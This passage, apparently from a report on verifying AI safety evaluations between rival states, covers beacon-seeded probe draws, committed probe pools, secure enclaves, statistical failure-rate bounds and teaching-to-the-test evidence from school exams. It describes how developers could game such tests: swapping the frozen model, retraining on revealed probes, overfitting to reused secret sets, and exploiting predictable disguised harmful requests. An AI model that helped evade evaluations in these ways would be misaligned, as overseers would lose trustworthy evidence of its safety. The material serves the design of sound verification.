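A randomness beacon, a public service that publishes fresh random numbers on a schedule, closes this gap. Each output of the beacon specified by NIST contains 512 new random bits with a time stamp, a signature and a commitment to the next output. Another beacon, drand, publishes a value every three seconds. Many organisations run it jointly, and Karamuk and colleagues assume that nobody can predict its output unless a threshold number of these organisations collude.

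NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* gives a general procedure. The parties publish a statement S of what they will do and which future beacon output they will use. When that output, R, appears, they use the hash H(S, R) as the seed. NIST points out that this protects auditors from accusations of bias and from the temptation to be biased.

A beacon alone wouldn't keep the probes secret, since the tested party would see R at the same moment as the verifier. NIST's refinement adds a secret number that someone has already committed to, so that even a dishonest beacon operator can't predict the seed. The states could therefore compute the seed as H(S, F, v, t, R). China wouldn't have to trust a beacon run by a US agency, because its own number would also help determine the seed.

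Couteau and colleagues suggest a lottery as another public source of randomness. Anyone able to rig a lottery would normally use that power to win money rather than to influence the test, though this argument is stronger for companies than for intelligence services.

### Probes that people wrote

Rerunning a program can't reproduce a probe that a person wrote. It may not reproduce one from a language model either, since the same model can word its output differently on different hardware. For such probes, the verifier can prepare a pool much larger than the test needs, commit to all of it, and then use the joint seed to select probes from it. Karamuk and colleagues cite a similar method that the Internet Engineering Task Force published for choosing committee members. That method fixes the list of candidates before the random numbers exist.

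The six-category test uses 200 probes per category, but the verifier might write 2,000 for each. It hashes every probe together with a secret random number called a salt and publishes the 12,000 hashes. Without the salts, the tested party could guess likely wordings, hash them and look for matches. After the freeze, the joint seed picks 200 entries in each category. The verifier can't swap in a different probe, because its hash wouldn't match the selected entry.

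The computing costs little, far less than paying people to write 12,000 good probes. Software by Karamuk and colleagues commits to 100,000 items in a fifth of a second on a laptop.

The hashes stop the verifier from changing the probes, and the seed stops it from picking among them, but the whole pool might still break the specification. The seed should therefore also select some unused probes for the verifier to open, which means publishing the text and the salt so that the tested party can check the hash and read the probe. If a fraction b of a large pool breaks the specification, the chance that m opened probes all look clean is

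(1 − b)^m.

With b = 10 percent and m = 100, this is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. For a small pool of n probes with k bad ones, Karamuk and colleagues use the exact chance, C(n − k, m)/C(n, m), where C(a, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from a. The exact chance is slightly lower because each clean probe drawn raises the share of bad ones among those left.

Opening 100 probes is much less likely to catch a small amount of cheating. If 1 percent of the pool is unfair, all 100 will look fair about 37 percent of the time. The damage is also smaller, because a test of 1,200 probes would include about 12 unfair ones, raising the failure rate by about 1 percentage point at most. That still matters when the states want to distinguish a model that fails 1 percent of the time from one that fails 5 percent.

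The verifier could open the unused probes before the test, so that the tested party has to object before anyone knows the score. Any probe the verifier fails to open should count as bad, because otherwise the verifier could withhold the bad ones. All these calculations assume that the inspectors can recognise an unfair probe.

A verifier could also skew the pool using only probes that would each pass inspection. If its writers know that the rival's model is easily fooled by requests disguised as fiction, they can disguise most of their requests that way. The specification can limit this by setting a quota for each disguise, which the tested party can check against the opened probes. It also helps if the verifier commits to the pool before it has any access to the model. NoCherry, by Karamuk and colleagues, doesn't solve this problem, because it guarantees only that the sample is drawn fairly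 from the committed items and leaves it to others to establish that those were the right items.

### Collected data and generated data

Couteau and colleagues distinguish between data that auditors collect from the world and data that they generate from a seed. Recorded conversations between a chatbot and its users are collected data. Nobody can choose or rerun the chance events that led a user to type a particular sentence. Generated data comes from a program, so anyone who has the program and the seed can reproduce it.

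This affects how many probes a third country would need to check a claimed failure rate after the test. In the protocols that Couteau and colleagues analyse, that number again depends on g, the gap between passing and failing rates. In the six-category test, the gap is 4 percentage points, so 1/g is 25 and 1/g² is 625. The numbers of probes needed are multiples of these.

With generated data, the model's owner grades a number of responses proportional to 1/g². The outsider regenerates and regrades a number proportional to 1/g, and the owner doesn't know in advance which ones. If the seed comes from a public value that appeared after the model was frozen, the owner can do its grading once and any number of outsiders can check it.

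With collected data, the outsider still regrades only the smaller number of samples, but it has to gather the larger number itself or trust whoever gathered them. Couteau and colleagues prove that no exchange with the owner can avoid this when the rates in question are well away from 0 and 100 percent. Failure rates in a safety test are usually close to zero, so the burden may be lighter there.

An outsider can only partly verify a test drawn from a committed pool of human-written probes. They can confirm that the seed selected the right entries, but they have to judge from the opened probes whether the writers followed their instructions.

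Generated data may not resemble what people actually ask. Couteau and colleagues measure the mismatch by total variation distance, τ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the generated and real distributions assign to any one set of inputs. A model's failure rates on generated and real requests can differ by at most τ, so if τ is 5 percentage points, a model that fails on 1 percent of generated requests might fail on up to 6 percent of real ones.

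The bound is looser for a single category. If a category makes up a share β of the generated probes, its failure rate can be off by as much as 2τ/(β − τ). With six equal categories and a τ of 1 percentage point, the error can reach nearly 13 points. The protocols don't measure τ, so the parties would need separate evidence that the generated requests are realistic.

### Checking that the frozen model gave the answers

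A developer could publish the fingerprint F of one model and answer the questions with another. If the test runs on computers that both states guard, both can check for this by hashing the model's files as they load and comparing the result with F.

If the model stays on the developer's own machines, the verifier could spot-check the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one way to do this. A neural network computes its output in layers, with each value calculated from values in the layer before. The developer records all these values. The verifier then picks a random output value and follows a random path back to the input, recomputing every value on the path with the correct model's weights. If a recomputed value doesn't match the recorded one, the record is false.

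In this idealised form, the checker can look up any weight it needs. In practice, the developer would have to reveal those weights and prove that they belong to the frozen model. One path also covers only a tiny part of a large network, so the checker would need many paths to catch a small change.

### Hiding both the model and the probes

Ideally, the verifier would never see the weights and the developer would never see the probes. Secure multi-party computation, the technique that Buchsbaum and colleagues proposed in 2018, can do this in principle. They tried it on a model that predicts the return on a loan, where the lender hid the model and the customer hid the financial data. Running the model's 32 small decision trees this way took 15.4 seconds on three servers.

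A modern language model is millions of times larger. Buchsbaum and colleagues expect the time to grow in proportion to size, so a single word of output could take years with their 2018 software. This estimate is crude, and the techniques may have improved since, but the gap is enormous. The protocol is also secure only if at most one of the three servers is corrupt, so two rivals would need a third party that neither could win over.

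Specialised hardware is much more developed. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also produces an attestation, which is a hash of the software it is running, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Each party can check the attestation before uploading its secrets through an encrypted connection.

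OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues ran Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate, inside an enclave with one NVIDIA H100 chip. AVERI, an institute that audits AI systems, encrypted the prompts and graded the outputs. Google didn't see the prompts, and AVERI didn't see the weights. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

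The pilot shows that the method works between cooperating organisations, but it would not have satisfied rivals. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. The enclave ran in Google's own cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders couldn't rebuild all the system software from source to confirm that it matched. Most of the people who wrote the paper work for Google or OpenMined, though they disclose these gaps. They also say that the largest models would need many linked chips, which they haven't yet tried.

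An enclave's security guarantees hold as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against the user. If a Chinese developer used a Google data centre with NVIDIA chips, both companies would be under US jurisdiction. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks today's confidential hardware is probably good enough for commercial models, but it might be "foolhardy" to rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. He suggests combining cryptographic commitments with a highly secure, neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

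*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes new hardware for this purpose. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof case with a second processor whose design every state can inspect. Opening the case would wipe the secret keys. The states would also have to monitor the supply chain, and Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions might have to compromise on security.

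A hardware enclave that both sides trusted could also carry out the draw. The verifier would submit v, and the tested party would submit t and the model. The enclave would then compute the seed, generate the probes and grade the responses with the agreed grader. The tested party would know that the probes followed the procedure without reading them. The verifier wouldn't see them early either, so it couldn't cancel an easy draw. Whoever hosts an enclave can still switch it off, as Trask and colleagues note, so the host should not receive the score before the other side does.

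### The price of revealing the probes

Without such hardware, the tested party has to see some probes after the test. The verifier can replace generated probes almost for free, but a pool of 12,000 human-written probes lasts only nine tests if each test uses 1,200 and reveals another 100.

Publishing v reveals every probe in a generated test at once. NIST mentions that the verifier could instead give a zero-knowledge proof that it had used v correctly, which would not disclose v. Karamuk and colleagues note that such proofs about evaluating or training models require far more computation than their own protocol.

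A pool allows a partial reveal if the test runs on hardware that hides the probes from the developer. The tested party can use the list of hashes to check that the seed picked the right entries, and it can judge the pool's quality from the entries that are opened. The rest can stay secret for later tests, but the tested party then can't contest the grading of particular responses because it can't read the questions.

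Some probes may be too dangerous to publish. Harack points out that a test of what a model understands about biological weapons may contain knowledge that a weapon maker could use. It could also show the tested state how much the verifier's scientists know. The verifier might show such probes, once opened, only to a few cleared experts from the tested state, in a room where they can read but not copy them.

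## What a pass proves, in numbers

Suppose the draw was fair, the model stayed frozen, and it passed all 1,200 probes of the six-category test. Its failure rate on the declared distribution could still be above zero, because the sample may not have included the probes it would fail.

Call that rate p. The model handles one random probe properly with probability 1 − p, and n independent probes with probability (1 − p)^n. The rate at which this probability drops to 5 percent is the solution of

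(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model gets through n test questions without a failure, the verifier can state with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. A model with a higher rate would pass the test less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

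For 1,200 probes, the bound is 0.25 percent. For the 200 probes in a single category, it is 1.5 percent.

The 1.5 percent bound for each category needs care if the agreement certifies the six categories separately, so that a model can pass on fraud and fail on weapons. A model that fails 1.5 percent of the probes in every category has a 5 percent chance of a clean result in each, and a 26 percent chance of getting at least one certificate it doesn't deserve. To keep that chance at 5 percent across all six, the parties can allow each category only a sixth of it, which raises the bound to 1 − (0.05/6)^(1/200), or about 2.4 percent. If a pass requires all 1,200 probes to be clean, the 1.5 percent bound holds for every category at once, because a model that is bad at one category can't pass without a clean result there.

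"95 percent confidence" describes how often the method errs, not the share of passing models that are within the bound. If a state submitted only models that fail on 0.3 percent of the distribution, about 1 in 37 would pass, and the bound would be wrong for every model that passed.

### When there are some failures

The same reasoning works if the model fails a few probes. The upper bound is the highest failure rate at which a result at least this good has at least a 5 percent chance. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) briefly proves that this bound is valid. As the true failure rate rises, seeing so few failures becomes less likely, so a model above the bound produces such a result at most 5 percent of the time. Twelve failures in 1,200 probes give a measured rate of 1 percent and an upper bound of about 1.6 percent.

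A verifier that accuses the rival's model of failing also needs a lower bound on the failure rate. The standard method for both bounds is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to samples of a model's output. If the verifier counts 24 failures, it can claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at least 1.4 percent. If it counts none, the lower bound is zero, and the test gives no evidence that the model ever fails.

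The specification should name the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes using a different formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to certify AI systems. It concedes that the inequality is "notoriously conservative" and could force developers to abandon models that are safe enough. For a clean test of 1,200 probes, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 3.5 percent, 14 times the exact bound.

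The verifier should also publish counts as well as percentages. Five failures in 1,200 is 0.4 percent, which rounds to zero, but the upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.9 percent, compared with 0.25 percent if there were no failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which looks at how AI developers report such results, points out that "0%" without a denominator or rounding rule doesn't establish that there were no failures.

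### Good models that fail and bad models that pass

A model that fails on 0.1 percent of the declared distribution has about a 30 percent chance of getting through 1,200 probes without a failure, since 0.999^1200 is 0.30. If the states regard a 0.1 percent failure rate as too dangerous, the test passes a bad model 30 percent of the time. If they regard that rate as acceptable, the test rejects a good model 70 percent of the time.

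Common public tests are smaller, so they miss rare failures more often. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a failure rate of 0.1 percent would have a 73 percent chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts. Getting that chance below 5 percent takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight test sets the paper reviews has 2,100. For a failure rate of 1 percent, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many.

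The two states in the example want to pass a model that fails 1 percent of probes and reject one that fails 5 percent. A rule allowing no failures would almost always reject the first model, because that model would get through 1,200 probes without a failure only about six times in a million.

The pass mark therefore has to allow some failures, and each extra failure it allows makes one error rarer and the other more common. These are the chances for one category of 200 probes:

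| Failures allowed | A model at 1 percent fails | A model at 5 percent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 32% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 5% | 3% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 12% |

Allowing four failures seems a fair compromise for a single category, but if the model has to pass all six, one with a 1 percent failure rate in each would fail at least one category 27 percent of the time. The developer would call that unfair, with some justification. More probes would help both sides. With 400 probes and ten failures allowed per category, a model with a 1 percent failure rate in each would fail at least one category less than 2 percent of the time, and a model with a 5 percent failure rate in some category would pass that category less than 1 percent of the time.

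The pass mark determines who bears the risk of bad luck, though negotiators could easily mistake it for a technical detail. The tested state will want a higher number in the first column, the verifier will want a lower one, and only extra probes can satisfy both.

### How many probes it takes to tell two rates apart

If a model's true failure rate is p, the rate measured on n questions will typically differ from it by about √(p(1 − p)/n) through chance alone. To tell apart two rates separated by g, this error must be small compared with g, so n must be several times p(1 − p)/g².

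The multiple depends on how often each side is willing to be wrong. With a 5 percent chance of each kind of error, distinguishing a rate of 48 percent from one of 52 percent takes about 1,700 probes. Distinguishing 1 percent from 5 percent, an equally wide gap, takes only about 170, because p(1 − p) is much smaller near zero. Distinguishing 1 percent from 2 percent takes about 1,550.

In the protocols of Couteau and colleagues, an untrusted owner does most of this work, and the verifier needs to run only about 1/g evaluations. In the simplest version, the owner hands over all its grades and the verifier regrades a random sample. If the owner has understated the failure rate by 1 percentage point, at least 1 grade in 100 must be false. By the rule of three again, a verifier that regrades 300 at random would miss all the false grades only about 5 percent of the time.

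With collected inputs, such as real conversations, the verifier still has to gather about 1/g² of them when the rates are well away from 0 and 100 percent. In the proof, an owner whose model has the worse of two rates replies exactly as an honest owner with the better rate would. The verifier's own samples are then its only independent evidence, and a small sample looks much the same at either rate. If the claim is that the model never fails and the verifier wants to catch a failure rate above g, about 3/g samples without a failure are enough, or 75 for a gap of 4 points.

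The owner's help is of little use in the six-category test. With the constants in the proof by Couteau and colleagues, a gap of 4 points and a 5 percent chance of error, the owner would grade about 22,000 responses and the verifier about 370. Working alone, the verifier would need 1,700 responses to tell a rate of 48 percent from 52 percent, but only 200 to tell 1 percent from 5 percent. The constants are probably looser than necessary, but even so, the method is better suited to rates nearer the middle, such as how often a model refuses harmless requests.

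### Probes that fail together

All these formulas assume that the probes are independent, which a test can violate without anyone cheating.

In the earlier case, the 1,200 probes consist of 60 basic requests with 20 variants each. If a model that falls for one variant always falls for the other 19, the test provides only 60 independent observations. A clean result then supports an upper bound of 4.9 percent on the failure rate, about 20 times the 0.25 percent that the rule of three gives for 1,200.

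Usually the variants will agree only partly. If r is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same request, and there are v variants of each, the n probes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (v − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. With r = 0.5, the 1,200 probes are worth about 114, and the bound is roughly 2.6 percent. With r = 0.1, they are worth about 414, and the bound is about 0.7 percent. A clean test offers no way to estimate r, because there are no failures to compare. The parties could estimate it beforehand by running weaker models on the practice set, or play safe and count only the basic requests.

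*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms in 20 separate components when testing its own method for evaluating AI systems, which gives an upper bound of 13.9 percent on the false-alarm rate. Splitting the same components by operating condition produces 54 rows, also without a false alarm, and lowers the bound to 5.4 percent. The paper bases its safety claim on the more cautious figure, from the 20 components.

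Probes can share a template as long as the program draws each one independently. In the toy test with four lists, many of the 1,000 probes use the same disguise, but each is drawn separately from all 300,000 possibilities, so the bound on the declared distribution is correct. The bound can be wrong if the procedure first draws a few basic requests and then produces many variants of each. Human writers can easily do the same when they fill a pool, and the pool's failure rate may then be far from the rate on everything the instructions allow.

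Repeating the same probe doesn't produce independent trials either. Ten runs of 1,200 probes give 12,000 responses but still only 1,200 different questions. Repetition can also change what the failure rate means. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance*, one Anthropic result counts tasks that each allow 30 attempts, and Google's report on its Gemini model counts a challenge as a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds. If a model has a 1 percent chance of giving in to a request on each independent attempt, it has a 26 percent chance of giving in at least once in 30 attempts. The specification has to define whether the pass mark applies to the rate per attempt or the rate over a set number of attempts.

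### Changed models and second attempts

The bound applies only to a model that was finalized before the probes were drawn. Suppose a model fails 24 of the 1,200 probes, and the developer, having seen them, trains it on just those 24 until it passes them. The model then passes all 1,200, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.25 percent, but the true failure rate could still be almost 2 percent. The protocols by Couteau and colleagues don't cover this case, since they assume that the owner can't change the model after seeing the probes.

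A repaired model therefore needs a new draw, which creates a smaller problem because each draw is another chance to pass by luck. A model that fails on 0.1 percent of the distribution has a 30 percent chance of passing a zero-failure test of 1,200 probes, but an 83 percent chance of passing at least one of five such tests, even if the developer changes nothing. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of attempts. Dividing a 5 percent risk among ten attempts allows 0.5 percent for each, and raises the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test from 0.25 to 0.44 percent.

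Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest the same correction for tests that many candidates take on one day, such as the SAT, the US college admission exam. In 2017 the organisers tested 1.8 million students with only seven versions, because everyone who took a given version took it at the same time. Two states could likewise test a batch of models together and reveal the probes once.

### Using the same secret set again

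If good probes are expensive, the verifier will want to keep them secret and reuse them on the next model. But the scores reveal some information about the probes even when nobody leaks one.

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 versions of a model that each fail on 2 percent of the declared distribution, but on different probes. On the same set of 1,200 secret probes, the versions would average 24 failures each, and the luckiest would typically have about 10. The developer could then repeatedly combine the changes that seemed to help and test the combinations, which would improve the scores without making the model any safer.

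*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) founded the study of this problem. If someone fixes all m models in advance, the number of probes needed to measure them all accurately grows only with the logarithm of m. If each model can depend on the scores of earlier ones, and the verifier reports exact scores, the number may have to grow in proportion to m, which is no better than using a new test for each model. The paper cites real examples from Kaggle's machine learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit models against one hidden test set. When the organisers score the best entries on a second, unused set, the results are often worse.

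Their method adds random noise to the scores. It uses differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about people without exposing any individual. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one item in the data hardly changes the probability of any answer. A developer who sees only the noisy scores therefore learns little about any one probe and can't fit a model to it. Dwork and colleagues prove that these scores stay close to the true rates on the whole distribution. The number of probes needed grows only with about the square root of the number of models tested, so n probes can test on the order of n² models, up to logarithmic factors. Other researchers have shown, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no method can go far beyond n² models without an impractical amount of computing.

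Buchsbaum and colleagues build on this work to propose a noisy pass-or-fail test, which they call the Threshold mechanism. The verifier adds noise to the model's total score before comparing it with the pass mark. With high probability, every model that clearly meets the mark passes and every model that clearly misses it fails, even if each developer designs its next model in response to the last verdict. Models close to the mark may get either verdict.

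The n² describes how the capacity grows, and it says little about a test of realistic size. The theorem requires n to be at least

(338/α²) · ln(8/δ),

where the mechanism needs a gap of 4α between clear passes and clear failures, and δ is a very small number that depends on the permitted error. For the two states' gap between 1 and 5 percent, α is 0.01. With a 5 percent chance of any wrong verdict, n comes to roughly 180 million probes. At 1,200 probes the theorem guarantees nothing. The mechanism may work better in practice than the proof can show, but a state would be unwise to accept that from its rival on trust.

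*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, a later paper by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), describes an algorithm called Thresholdout that fits this setting. It compares a model's score on data the developer already has, such as a practice set, with its score on the secret set. If the two are close, the verifier repeats the practice score, which the developer could have worked out alone. If they differ, which is a sign that the developer has fitted the model to the practice set, the verifier reports the secret score with added noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the secret set can no longer be used. Thresholdout's guarantee, too, needs millions of probes at the accuracy the two states want.

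The other approach, which works for small tests, is to count how many different things the developer could have learned. Suppose the verifier announces only pass or fail, and the developer stops at its first pass. Before the tenth attempt there is only one possible history, nine failures in a row, so the tenth model can depend on the secret probes only through those failures. The risks from each attempt then add up as they would with fresh draws, and ten attempts on the same 1,200 probes give the same bound of 0.44 percent. If the verifier instead uses the set to test ten models, with any mixture of passes and fails, there are up to 2⁹ = 512 possible histories before the last test, and a clean result supports a bound of about 0.8 percent.

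So a verifier could safely reuse a modest set of secret questions a few times without adding noise, as long as it reveals only the verdicts. Rivals will probably accept this only if the test runs on hardware both sides trust.

### The exact statement

If a test of 1,200 independent probes finds no failures, the verifier can state with 95 percent confidence that the model fails on at most 0.25 percent of the declared distribution. This bound applies to the model with the published fingerprint, run at the agreed settings, and to failures as judged by the agreed grader. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound on real failures doubles to 0.5 percent. Neither bound covers requests that the generating procedure would never produce.

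To show that a model's failure rate is below 0.1 percent, a state needs about 3,000 probes without a failure. If people used the model a million times a day, and their use resembled the test, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 1,000 failures a day. Most real requests are harmless, so the actual number should be much lower. If one request in a thousand were of the kind the test covers, there would be about one failure a day. To show that the model fails less than once in a million such requests, the verifier would need about 3 million probes without a failure.

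## What exams with a public syllabus have shown

In a school exam, the syllabus corresponds to the specification, the sealed paper to the secret draw, and past papers to the practice set. Teachers are like the AI developer, since they know what the exam covers, care about the score, and decide how to prepare for it.

The SAT shows how much an examiner can publish without giving away the questions. According to Truong and colleagues, the College Board, which runs the SAT, publishes detailed test specifications, the reasons for its choice of content, and studies of how well scores predict college grades for different demographic groups. It keeps the live questions confidential, forbids test takers to disclose them, and has supervisors monitor the exam.

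American test takers have also won some of the rights that a tested state would want. *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, by Phelps, describes a 1979 New York law that lets students see the corrected answers and makes test developers report how they established that a test is reliable. The law resembles the reveal step in a test between states. In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), a student who had failed Florida's graduation exam argued that the state could not deny her a diploma over material her schools had never taught, and the court agreed. The ruling is an argument for a public specification.

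Coaching seems to raise SAT scores surprisingly little. Phelps cites a 1990 review by Becker that found gains of about 9 points on the verbal section and 16 on mathematics, on scales that run for several hundred points. That is encouraging for relying on a secret draw, but commercial courses are short, and Powers noted that much larger gains would take almost as much time as full-time schooling. Schoolteachers have that much time, and an AI developer can give a model far more practice than any coaching course could.

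### One district and three unfamiliar tests

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) looked at what happens when schools prepare for the same test year after year. They studied third-graders, aged about eight or nine, in a large, poor American city district that they promised not to name. In the typical school in their sample, three-quarters of third-graders received free lunch.

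The district published each school's scores on a commercial multiple-choice test. It used one test, which Koretz and colleagues call Test C, until 1986, then switched to another, Test B. Scores were in grade equivalents, which count a school year as ten months. An average American pupil in the spring of third grade scores 3.7, meaning the seventh month of third grade.

In 1986, the last year of Test C, the median school scored 4.25 in mathematics. The next year, on the new Test B, the median was 3.7. By 1990 it was back up to 4.3, so the schools appeared to have recovered. Koretz and colleagues then gave the old Test C to 840 pupils in 36 of the schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below the 1986 median, even though scores on Test B had risen.

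Koretz and colleagues also gave random groups of classes one of three other tests and compared each pupil's result with the same pupil's score on Test B:

- A parallel form of Test B had new questions of the same kinds. About 135 pupils took it a few weeks after the official test.
- About 750 pupils took Test C, which was also multiple-choice and which no longer counted for anything.
- About 700 pupils took a new mathematics test, and about 600 a new reading test. Researchers wrote these to match the content of Test B and the district's curriculum, but used other formats, such as open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer.

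Unfamiliar formats might simply be harder, so the researchers gave the new test and Test B to pupils in two other districts that did not prepare for Test B, and used their results to put the two tests on one scale. A pupil with no special preparation for Test B should then get about the same score on both.

| Test compared with Test B | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel form | 1 month lower, same percentile | 1 month lower, 2 percentile points lower |
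| Test C | 7 months lower, 16 percentile points lower | no difference in months, 4 percentile points lower |
| Matched content, other formats | 7 months lower, 15 percentile points lower | 3 months lower, 7 percentile points lower |

Lorrie Shepard, who worked on the study, later gave slightly different figures in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003). In mathematics, she reported drops of 8 months on Test C and 7 on the matched test. In reading, she reported a drop of 3 months on both. The 8 is probably the average gap between schools' median scores, which was nearly 8 months in the 1991 paper. The gap between the median schools was 6 months, and the gap for pupils who took both tests was 7. Her 3 months for reading on Test C also matches the average across schools, but the pupil comparison shows no drop in months. The mathematics result therefore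 holds on any of these measures, while the reading result is weaker.

The parallel form is like a fresh secret draw from the same declared distribution in a safety test. Pupils did as well on it as on the official test, so they had not merely memorised the official questions. Test C and the matched test are like off-specification probes, which cover the same subject with questions the agreed procedure would not produce. Pupils showed much less skill in mathematics on these than on the official test. The district would have found nothing wrong if it had checked its results by drawing new questions every year from the Test B design.

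The gap also varied widely between schools. In mathematics, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. Only five did better on Test C, by about three months at most. The best school on Test B had a median of 8.4, and the best on Test C had 5.1. Koretz and colleagues warn that the scale of Test B stretches at the top, which explains some of this. Even so, a very high score on the familiar test could mean excellent teaching or thorough preparation for that test, and a parent couldn't tell which from the score alone.

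### The case against the study

Phelps thinks researchers have treated this one study as proof of far more than it can support. Nobody can replicate it, because Koretz and colleagues never named the district or the tests. They presented it at a conference as preliminary findings, and it never went through peer review. They say only that people in the district "perceived" the test as high-stakes, without explaining which people or why.

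Phelps also suggests that the pupils may not have tried as hard on tests that didn't count. Koretz and colleagues included the parallel form largely to check this. It didn't count either, and pupils scored almost the same on it as on the official test. Phelps replies that this result is suspicious, because most experiments find that motivation has a large effect, and that perhaps the official test had no real stakes. But the pressure may have fallen more on teachers than on the eight-year-olds, who might have tried equally hard on any test a teacher gave them.

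Despite the result on the parallel form, part of the seven-month gap could still be due to lack of effort. Pupils had taken Test B a few weeks earlier, and the practice could have raised their scores by about as much as boredom lowered them. Koretz and colleagues admit that they cannot separate the two effects. On a less familiar test, the practice would help less and the boredom would remain, so scores would be lower.

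Phelps thinks cheating best explains inflated scores. In 1987 John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, found that every state reported that its elementary pupils scored above the national average. Schools bought the tests off the shelf and gave them themselves, often with little security, and some teachers could read the questions in advance. Phelps reanalysed Cannell's data and found that states with high-stakes tests showed, if anything, less inflation.

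But Phelps's regression covers only 20 states, and it doesn't support the cheating explanation either. States with tighter security had very slightly more score inflation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Phelps himself says the data can't test the security explanation well, because a state could describe its strict rules for one exam while the inflated scores came from another. If teachers in the unnamed district had known the exact questions in advance, scores should have dropped on the parallel form, unless the teachers had seen that form too.

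Phelps objects that teachers are supposed to teach the agreed syllabus. He compared four states' standards for data and probability in the early grades. North Carolina expected third-graders to count permutations and combinations, and the other three didn't. He asks why a pupil in Tennessee should do equally well on a test written for Arizona. A tested state could similarly argue that its developers did everything the specification asked and that the verifier has no right to complain about anything else.

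This defence is reasonable for the district's scores on Test C but weaker for its scores on the matched test, which covered the same content in other formats. Its strength also depends on what the test is for. Koretz and colleagues doubt that many citizens care about "mathematics as tested by Test B but not Test C." A state that wants its power grid to be safe from a rival's model cares even less whether a dangerous request is on the agreed list.

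Exams with a public syllabus may still improve real learning. Phelps cites the economist John Bishop, who found that pupils in places with high-stakes graduation exams did better on separate, no-stakes tests than pupils in places without them, even when the graduation exam was still several years away. Rising exam scores can exaggerate a real improvement. Shepard says this happened in Texas, where a national sample test with no stakes for schools showed progress, but less than the state's own exam did.

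### Predictable questions

A syllabus may look broad even though the exam tests the same few topics each time. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, cites an example from Koretz of a test that always has questions on regular polygons and never on irregular ones. Irregular polygons are no harder to test, but once teachers notice the pattern, they have little reason to spend time teaching irregular polygons.

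*Teaching to the Test in the NCLB Era* (Jennings and Bearak, 2014) looked for this pattern in the mathematics and English tests of three states. The tests predictably emphasised some of the official standards and left others out, and a few standards often accounted for a large share of the marks. Pupils did better on questions about the standards that had carried more weight in earlier years, most likely because teachers had concentrated on them. This result answers part of Phelps's complaint because it doesn't depend on one anonymous district, but the study didn't repeat the experiment of giving the same pupils two different tests.

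Pupils can also learn a topic only in the form in which the exam presents it. Shepard describes a question in which third-graders had to circle one-third of three ice cream cones. In the district's practice materials, they had to circle one-third of three umbrellas. A pupil who has practised only this can get full marks by circling one object, and may not know how to circle two-thirds of nine sticks.

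An experiment by Marilyn Koczor, which Shepard also reports, shows how large the effect can be. Koczor trained some pupils only to turn Roman numerals into Arabic ones and others only to do the reverse. She then tested a random half of each group in the direction they had practised and the other half in the opposite direction. Pupils tested in the opposite direction scored 35 to 50 percentile points lower. Because Koczor assigned pupils at random, differences between districts, curricula or levels of security cannot explain the gap. But the experiment comes from an unpublished doctoral thesis and tested one narrow skill, and the pupils had practised nothing else.

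Two states writing a specification therefore need a declared distribution that is broad in practice as well as on paper. A generating procedure might allow 30 disguises for a harmful request but use three of them 90 percent of the time. If the verifier revealed the probes after each test, developers would soon notice this pattern, even without a practice set.

### Audit questions inside the exam

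Giving pupils a second exam is expensive, and they may not take it seriously. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposed placing audit questions inside the live exam instead. An audit question tests a skill from the syllabus in a way that teachers have not learned to expect. Pupils answer it with the rest of the exam, so they have the same reason to try.

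The audit questions may be harder than the ordinary ones, so the examiner has to compare schools by the gap between their scores on the two sets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pupils in schools that do little test preparation get 70 percent of the ordinary questions right and 65 percent of the audit questions. Pupils in another school get 85 percent and 67 percent. The first gap, 5 points, reflects the difficulty of the audit questions. The second is 18 points, so about 13 points probably come from preparation for the familiar questions. This school's pupils are slightly better than the others, by about 2 points on the audit questions, but the ordinary questions exaggerate their lead to 15 points.

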